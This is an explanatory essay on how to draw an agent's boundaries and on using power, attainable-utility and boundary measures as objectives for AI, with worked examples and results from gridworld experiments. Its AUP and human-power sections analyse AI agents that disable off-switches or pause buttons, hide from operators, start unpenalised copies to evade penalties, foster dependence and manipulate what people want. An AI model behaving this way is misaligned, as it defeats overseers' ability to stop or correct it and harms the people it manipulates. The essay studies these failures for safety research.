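One way to avoid the circularity is to choose the boundary that the least information crosses, since this criterion doesn't refer to control. The program in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* works roughly this way. Hallgren's *Markov Blanket Discovery via Minimum Cut* proposes drawing a graph in which the weight of each connection is the mutual information between two variables. A standard algorithm then splits the graph in two by removing the set of connections with the lowest total weight.

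If the weights measure information between pairs of variables, the lamp is a counterexample to Hallgren's argument that finding a Markov blanket and finding a minimum cut are the same problem. When separate fair coin tosses set the two switches, no two of the three variables share any information, although any two determine the third. The graph therefore has no connections with positive weight, so it can't be used to find the bottom switch's Markov blanket, which contains both the lamp and the top switch.

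Even a better measure of leakage would need additional conditions, because a boundary around the whole world has no leakage. The measure would also need to distinguish between interacting agents, which Zarncke's program fails to do.

### Finding agents by experiment

Zarncke notes that people often identify agents by prodding them to see whether they evade. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns a similar idea into an algorithm. It formalizes DeepMind's causal definition of agents as systems that adapt when the effects of their actions change.

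Their example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. Cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. The mouse has a 70% chance of getting the cheese if it chooses right and a 30% chance if it chooses left. If an experimenter reverses the cheese probabilities and the mouse has time to learn, it starts choosing left.

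The model has an ordinary variable for each event, such as where the mouse lands, and a *mechanism* variable for the rule behind it, such as how often the mouse slips. An experimenter can change an event once, without warning, or change a rule for good and let the mouse adapt. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Change each variable and each rule in turn while holding the others fixed, and record what responds.
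2. Find rules that adapt to other rules but stop adapting when their own variable no longer affects anything. In the example, this identifies the mouse's choice as a decision.
3. Find what each decision is for by cutting a variable off from its later effects. If the decision still adapts to that variable's rule, the agent values the variable for its own sake. The mouse values cheese in this way but not its position, because it stops caring about slipping if its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese.
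4. Group connected decisions and goals into agents.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the right decisions, goals and agents under five assumptions. These require, among other things, that agents respond optimally to every change and that experimenters can install any rule in a way the agent can learn about. The proof also excludes separate agents with the same goal. For example, if a human and a robot share one goal, the algorithm wrongly labels them as one agent. This seriously limits its use for measuring how much power the human has relative to the robot.

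Under this test, a thermostat by itself is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

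The experiment can therefore settle the question only after someone has chosen what to include in the model. Kenton and colleagues say that their categories depend on the model's variables. If the model omits a decision but includes its direct effects, the algorithm labels those effects as decisions. In a stairwell model without the bottom switch, the lamp could count as the resident's decision.

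A model's level of detail can also change how many agents it contains. In some reinforcement learning systems, an *actor* chooses actions using a *critic*'s predictions of how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed model, the two count as separate agents, because the actor tries to choose actions with high predicted reward and the critic tries to predict accurately. In a coarser model, they form one agent that seeks reward. Both models are accurate, but a model with the critic as the only agent would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings.

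### Choosing the most predictive description

Another option is to treat something as an agent when doing so helps predict its behaviour, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed. Abel and colleagues suggest that a similar principle could select the frame. Laurent Orseau and colleagues formalised Dennett's idea in 2018 by counting a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly by assuming it has a goal.

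Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this definition. First, a single choice between two actions already has such a short description that a goal can't make it shorter. Second, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves as if it had the goal of stopping the water. An experiment with a wider pipe would show that it has no such goal, because the rock would not adapt.

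Short descriptions can also hide who has power over whom. Suppose each stairwell switch is up on a random half of evenings, but the two are always in opposite positions. Describing the switches separately takes 2 bits per evening, and describing them together takes 1. Describing them together saves the same amount whether the residents agree on a plan or one obeys the other's orders. A rule that merged the residents into a single agent whenever this shortened the description would therefore merge them even when one was giving the other orders.

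### Agents made of the same stuff as their world

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, December 2025) presents a theory that starts from a world containing the agent. The theory covers worlds that can run any computation and in which the same local rule applies everywhere. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell's colour two steps ahead requires knowing its present colour and those of the 24 cells around it.

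The world's rule therefore gives any finite group of cells a boundary, because the present states of the group and the surrounding cells determine the group's next state. An agent in such a world is an automaton whose inputs, outputs and internal memory are all made of cells. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the automaton's input cells are exactly the cells that determine its internal state over some number of steps, the usual reinforcement learning division between agent and environment applies. The automaton then acts like a policy with memory in an environment it observes only partly.

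This boundary depends on how the world's rule works rather than on control, so it avoids the circularity. But every finite patch of cells, including an empty one, has such a boundary. The theory shows when a given automaton has a proper interface, but not which patches are agents.

Lewandowski and colleagues give another reason why an agent's size matters. They prove that an automaton's capacity cannot exceed the size of its internal memory, so there are always sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot produce. An automaton with 100 two-coloured memory cells can be in at most $2^{100}$ internal states. Extending the boundary to include another 100 cells of memory raises the limit to $2^{200}$. A notebook beside a person has a similar effect if we count it as part of the person's memory.

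### Using more than one cut

If no method picks out a single boundary, we can calculate power for several and state which boundary each result uses. Tsiokos treats the time horizon and the choice of what counts as outside as part of specifying the model. On this view, both results for the stairwell are correct: the resident has 0 bits of power, and the household has 1 bit.

The purpose of the measurement can then guide the choice of boundary. An electrician checking the wiring may treat whoever sets the switches as one agent. Someone asking whether one resident can stop the other from turning on the lights needs to treat them as two agents, even if a single agent would leak less information or have a shorter description.

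Some conclusions about guarantees hold for many boundaries at once, because widening an agent never removes a guarantee. A team can guarantee anything that any one of its members can, so if the team can't guarantee an outcome, no member can. For example, if a blown fuse prevents the household from guaranteeing light, neither resident can guarantee it. Empowerment has no equally general rule, as the device that read the top switch showed, so changing the boundary may require a new calculation.

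## Power and boundary measures as objectives and limits for AI

Researchers have proposed using these measures to penalize an AI for changing what it can achieve, reward it for preserving people's power, or forbid it from crossing the boundaries of people and institutions. A flaw that hardly matters when measuring power can matter much more in an objective, because an AI pursuing that objective may exploit the flaw.

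### A penalty for changing what an AI could achieve

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addresses the damage an AI can do when its designers give it the wrong reward function, as they often do. The designers can correct the function after seeing a mistake, but by then a factory robot, for example, may have broken expensive equipment. Such damage makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have specified. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) therefore discourages an agent from changing how well it could achieve a set of auxiliary goals, which the designers may even pick at random.

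Let $R$ be the reward for the task and $R_1,\dots,R_N$ the auxiliary rewards. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the discounted reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then acted optimally for $R_i$. Writing $\varnothing$ for the action of doing nothing, the agent's new reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

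A larger $\lambda$ makes the agent more cautious. For example, say there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner lowers one to 4 and leaves the other at 10, so the penalty is $(6/20)\lambda = 0.3\lambda$. If the push also raised the other goal's value to 16, the average would still be 10, as it is when the agent does nothing, but the penalty would double to $0.6\lambda$. AUP thus discourages trading some abilities for others, even though such trades can leave an average such as POWER unchanged.

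The penalty depends on what the agent compares its action with. Comparing with the starting state would penalise a robot for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and could give it a reason to prevent those changes. If the comparison is with a world in which the robot had never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that step.

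They also penalise increases in ability, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage a robot from hiding from operators who are about to switch it off. Hiding would greatly increase what the robot could achieve compared with doing nothing.

This safeguard can fail when the comparison extends only one step ahead. Suppose the operators will switch the agent off unless it disables the off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. With $\gamma=0.996$, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth only 1 less, because an agent with that goal would disable the switch at the next step instead. Turner and colleagues address this by comparing what the agent could achieve after several more steps of doing nothing, by which time it would be off.

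They tested these choices in five small gridworlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, looking several steps ahead | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, looking one step ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
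| AUP, penalising only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

In one test, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect, but $\lambda$ had to stay below 1. Reaching the target ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero and made the penalty exactly $\lambda$. The agent therefore earned $1-\lambda$ for finishing, and it never finished if $\lambda$ was above 1.

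Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life with billions of possible states. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing cells of certain colours, while the experimenters separately tracked how much it disturbed green patterns. They used a single auxiliary reward, the output of a network that had learned to compress the screen into one number. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

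| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% as many | Higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% as many | Lower |
| Create cells, with others appearing at random | 39% as many | 11% higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% as many | About the same |

A cruder penalty on every changed cell prevented more side effects than AUP when the agent had to remove cells and when there were more green patterns, but with this penalty the agent usually earned no reward when cells appeared at random. AUP also remained sensitive to $\lambda$, and the agent stopped moving when $\lambda$ was high.

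These results concern side effects in games. Turner's later dissertation, which includes both studies, offers no method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. Other researchers have kept parts of the idea. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the comparison with doing nothing but penalises only negative effects, the choice that failed the off-switch test. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers and adjusts the penalty's strength as failures occur.

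A more basic limitation is that AUP protects the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. Suppose a robot takes the only key to a building and opens the door whenever a resident asks. It can still bring about nearly everything it could before, including a resident getting home, so its penalty is close to zero even though the residents can no longer get home without the robot.

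### A reward for preserving human power

Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by measuring people's power directly. Their objective starts from individual power $I_h(s)$, which combines person $h$'s chances of attaining each of many possible goals. The robot then combines the individual scores into

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},\qquad \xi>0.$$

Each term in the sum is one person's shortfall. When $\xi=1$, the shortfall is 1 for someone with no bits of power and halves with each extra bit. In each of the following examples, two people have 4 bits in total.

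| Individual powers | Sum of shortfalls | $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 0 and 4 | 1.06 | −0.09 |

Heitzig and Potham chose this form because their main concern is disempowerment. They require that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one improves the score, and that adding an all-powerful person leaves it unchanged. With $\xi=1$, taking away someone's last choice between two options raises their shortfall from 0.5 to 1. Another person who starts with 1 bit can't offset this loss, however much power that person gains, because their own shortfall can fall by at most 0.5.

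This protection weakens in larger groups. If two other people each go from 1 bit to more than 2 bits, their gains outweigh one person's loss of their last choice. Protecting that choice against any gains by $k$ others who start with 1 bit each requires $\xi\ge\log_2(k+1)$, which is about 20 for a million people. At that value, the score depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power.

The score also falls as more people are counted. One person with 1 bit gives a score of 1, two give 0, and three give −0.58. If the dead dropped out of the sum, a robot could raise its score by killing people, and if newborns were added, every birth would lower it. Heitzig and Potham define the sum for a fixed set of people, and acknowledge that problems of population ethics, and of who counts as human, are likely to arise in large applications.

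To include the future, the robot adds up discounted shortfalls over time:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb E\left[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\right].$$

Raising $\eta$ makes the robot prefer steadier power over time, and raising $\rho$ makes it prefer more certainty about how much power people will have. For example, the robot might choose between two plans for two people. In the first, one person has 1 bit of power and the other has 2 bits today, and they swap tomorrow. In the second, both have 1 bit today and 2 bits tomorrow. Without discounting, the plans tie when $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ are all 1, but raising $\eta$ to 1.1 makes the robot prefer the first.

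This formula comes from the August 2026 version of the objective. If $\rho=1$ and people's individual powers are the same, it ranks situations exactly as Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version did. The later work adds $\rho$ and derives more of the formula from axioms.

The robot chooses each action $a$ with a probability proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q_r(s,a)}$, where $Q_r(s,a)$ is the long-term score that the action leads to from state $s$. Heitzig and Potham recommend this *soft* maximisation over always choosing the highest-scoring action because the measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and pushing it to its maximum could sacrifice them. With $\beta_r=5$, an action that scores 1 bit higher than another is 32 times as likely, so the robot picks the better of two such actions 97% of the time. But if 1,000 distinct actions each score 1 bit less than the best one, the robot picks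 one of them 97% of the time. The safety of soft maximisation therefore depends on how finely the designers divide the robot's actions.

### How a robot with this objective would behave

Heitzig and Potham expect such a robot to explain in advance how it will respond to commands, share resources fairly evenly and follow useful social norms. They also expect it to check orders that may be mistakes. Suppose a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and makes mistakes equally often when confirming. The robot acts only if the order and all confirmations agree, and otherwise starts again. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89 without confirmation, 0.96 with one confirmation and slightly lower with two, so the robot asks once. Empowerment does not account for human mistakes, so a robot that maximised it would have no reason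 to ask.

Heitzig and Potham's analysis of stop buttons is less reassuring. In one model, a person has $y$ bits of power with a robot's help and only $x$ without it. The robot will usually disable a button that destroys it, because the person would lose its help for good. It leaves a pause button working unless the person is too likely to use the buttons or the difference $y-x$ is too large. So the robot has more reason to disable the pause button the more the person depends on it. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases measured human power. But someone may want to pause a robot because they doubt its measurements.

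The robot may also mislead people about one another. If everyone wrongly believes that others will cooperate, they may all attain more of their goals than if they knew the truth. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty for the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts. A robot doing research for people may also, as a side effect, make discoveries only it can understand, and so gain more power than they do.

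Earlier work on assistants used empowerment, which is hard to compute. Heitzig and Potham describe two workarounds. Du and colleagues (2020) replaced empowerment with the variance of the states a person reaches by acting at random, and Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a network to estimate it. Heitzig and Potham tested their own objective in a small gridworld where a locked door separated a simulated person from their destination. The robot did not know the destination and treated every open square as a possible goal.

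The robot first learned how a person would act for each possible goal, then learned its own behaviour with $\zeta=2$, $\xi=1$, $\eta=1.1$ and $\beta_r=5$. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the person's way. Opening a door earns a large reward under this objective. If the open door lets someone reach 16 squares instead of 4, for example, their power rises from 2 bits to 4, ignoring delays and mistakes.

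The experiment shows that an AI can learn a useful sequence of actions without guessing anyone's goal. It included only one person, so it couldn't test fairness between people, and that person behaved much as the robot's model assumed. It also involved no button, persuasion or real user, so it did not test the more worrying predictions.

### A rule against crossing boundaries

Critch's measure of infiltration captures information that reaches a system's interior without passing through perception. Critch also proposes using boundaries to guide AI, arguing that others can often detect a boundary from outside but usually have to infer preferences from behaviour. Davidad Dalrymple, who works on mathematical safety guarantees for AI, has proposed including respect for boundaries in a minimal set of rules meant to prevent catastrophe without having to capture all of morality.

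Critch illustrates acceptable conduct with an electrician. The customer lets the electrician into the house to make repairs, and the repairs may affect the rest of the customer's life. But the electrician may not enter uninvited to unplug a heater, even to prevent an electrical fault, or use a repaired thermostat to send emails from the customer's account. An AI would likewise have a goal and a *scope*, which limits the means it may use and sometimes what it should think about.

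Such a rule would forbid an AI from drugging someone, reading their thoughts with a hidden scanner, or breaking into a company's computers to alter its accounts. It would permit surgery with the patient's consent and offering a better product that drives a company out of business. Because all real boundaries leak a little, the rule also needs a threshold. Otherwise, a robot would break it just by walking and shaking the floor under someone's feet.

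Designers must also decide whether the AI should only avoid crossing boundaries itself or also stop others from crossing them. An AI that only has to avoid crossing boundaries may stand by while one person attacks another, but a duty to prevent every crossing could justify watching everyone all the time.

The rule leaves out clean air and water. People take in both through normal openings in their boundaries, so an AI could poison a river or use up the oxygen in a room without forcing its way into anyone. One remedy is to give life-supporting systems their own boundaries, and Critch includes these systems among those an AI should not disrupt. However, it is hard to say where a river or the atmosphere ends, and a clean but empty reservoir would still leave people thirsty. The human-power objective handles this case better, because people without water can attain very few of their goals.

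### Dependence, copies and gradual loss

The human-power objective does not always prevent dependence. Suppose a person has 3 bits of power with or without an assistant. If they let the assistant do everything, they will have 4 bits while it works but, having lost their skills, 0 bits if it fails. With $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ all equal to 1, their shortfall is 0.125 if they stay independent. If they become dependent and the assistant fails with probability $p$, their expected shortfall is

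$$0.0625\,(1-p)+p.$$

This is below 0.125 whenever $p$ is less than 1 in 15, so an assistant that believes it is more reliable than that will encourage dependence. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume some chance that it will start to act at random or even try to minimise human power. Someone has to choose the size of this assumed risk, which determines how much independence people keep.

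A boundary rule permits dependence if people accept it freely, since nothing crosses their boundaries without consent. AUP also permits dependence, as in the example of the robot with the only key.

Copies and tools cause more trouble for AUP and boundary rules than for the human-power objective. Suppose an AI under AUP starts a copy of itself that has no penalty. The copy then acts whether or not the original does anything, so its actions belong to the baseline and add nothing to the original's penalty. The original is penalized only for starting the copy, and that penalty may be very small if the effects are slow to appear. Similarly, an AI can easily evade a rule against crossing boundaries if the rule applies to one running program but not to its copies, its tools or the people it hires. The human-power objective can measure people's power without locating the AI's boundary, though the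 AI must still predict what its copies will do.

Gradual loss of control is harder to detect because it may involve no boundary crossing and no single large change. Heitzig and Potham cite Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for the argument that automated decision-making can gradually disempower people. Suppose people hold 100 posts and can veto any policy as long as they keep at least half, and 100 separate AI systems each replace one person. Only the replacement that leaves people with 49 posts removes the veto. Each of the other 99 systems can correctly find that its own action, compared with doing nothing, doesn't affect the veto. A limit on the total number of replacements would work better than a separate penalty for each system, but some institution would have to oversee all the systems.

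People can also lose power while keeping all their formal rights. For example, a town council might ask an AI to draft its decisions. The council may reject any draft, so what it can guarantee on paper never changes, and infiltration is zero because the drafts arrive through normal channels. But if the staff who checked the drafts leave or forget how, the council may approve whatever it receives. Its individual power would then fall, but only if the model of the council included the ability to check drafts. A low rejection rate wouldn't prove this loss, because the drafts may have improved. Auditors could get better evidence by occasionally inserting flawed drafts and counting how many the council catches.

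### Persuasion and the picture of free will

Suppose an AI persuades every resident of a building, through ordinary conversation, to want a dark stairwell. The residents can still choose light or darkness, so their individual power stays at 1 bit. No boundary rule forbids the conversation, because the words reach the residents through their ears. AUP penalises the conversation only if it changes what the AI could achieve. All three approaches allow an AI to change what people want without reducing their power to get it.

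A narrower rule that forbids manipulation requires a way to tell manipulation from good advice. Critch describes people who let others change their preferences as having a kind of opening in their boundaries. Bayes' theorem is a rule for how beliefs should respond to evidence, but there is no equally accepted rule for how preferences should change. Critch doesn't think people should close the opening, because adopting some of one another's preferences helps them cooperate.

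Steven Byrnes studies how to make AI safe if its motivations work somewhat like those of a human brain. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that the distinction between empowerment and manipulation may have no precise definition. Byrnes starts by observing that people tend to trace an action back to someone's free will and stop there, as if nothing had caused that will. In this view, empowerment means that a person gets what they want of their own free will. Manipulation means that a person's action really traces back to someone else's will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people say that Bob is behind the result.

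Byrnes objects that nothing in the world matches this picture, because people's deepest desires also have causes, including their biology, upbringing and circumstances. An AI that models people well will see those causes and know that anything it says, even a plain fact, affects what people go on to want. The concept of manipulation it learned from people may then no longer constrain its plans. Byrnes adds that people who become skilled at influencing others usually describe what they do as inspiration or leadership. An AI that wanted both to avoid manipulation and to reach some other goal might likewise shift social norms gradually while regarding each step as helpful advice.

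One obvious fix is an AI that doesn't care what people end up believing, but Byrnes thinks it would be a poor teacher, because explaining a difficult idea well requires caring whether the listener understands. Limiting the size of an AI's impact doesn't help, since good advice can change a life as much as manipulation can. Byrnes dismisses AUP because it relies on the same idea that agents freely choose what to do.

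This last criticism is weaker than the rest, because AUP, empowerment and individual power all describe what would follow if an agent acted in one way or another, and none requires the choice to be uncaused. Engineers can likewise compute the capacity of a switch without knowing why anyone flips it. However, these measures still cannot show whether a change in a person's goals was legitimate, because they either take those goals as given or consider many possible goals equally.

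Several replies to Byrnes try to keep the concepts without relying on free will. Max Harms points to control theory, in which a system controls a quantity if it acts to reduce the gap between that quantity and a target, a definition that doesn't require anything uncaused. Harms also separates a person's values from their plans. An AI that tells someone a shop is closed changes their plan, while one that tells them harrowing stories about pigs may change how much they care about pigs. Harms's provisional rule allows the first and forbids the second, unless the stories offset some other pressure on the person's values. Byrnes concedes that an initial criticism of this rule may have been overstated, but does not know how to give a brain-like AI such an abstract goal. Harms acknowledges that the rule would also block some changes that people would welcome.

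Jacob Cannell, who has argued for building AI that empowers people, accepts that manipulation may sometimes be the best way to increase someone's long-term power. He considers this a trade-off for any approach to alignment and compares it to the one parents face with their children. His concession means that maximising a person's power does not by itself rule out manipulating them.

Another commenter proposes judging a change by whether the person would trust the process that caused it. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect to enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in their desires as legitimate. This standard relies on people's present judgement and does not require an uncaused will. However, an AI that had already influenced their judgement could get them to approve of further changes.

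Another suggestion is to check whether the outcome of a conversation depends on who the AI is talking to. If an AI wants everyone to choose pink ponies, it may tailor its words to each listener, but every listener ends up choosing them. With good advice, people who start with different values usually make different choices. The test measures how much information a person's earlier values give about their later choice. If there are eight equally common kinds of people, this is 0 bits when they all choose ponies and 3 bits when each kind makes a different choice.

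The test fails in both directions. A good arithmetic teacher brings everyone to the same answer, so low dependence on the listener can be a sign of good teaching about facts. And an AI that persuaded everyone who preferred ponies to prefer mermaids, and vice versa, would get a perfect score, because, just as a remote with scrambled buttons conveys as much information as a working one, each person's final preference would still depend on their original one.
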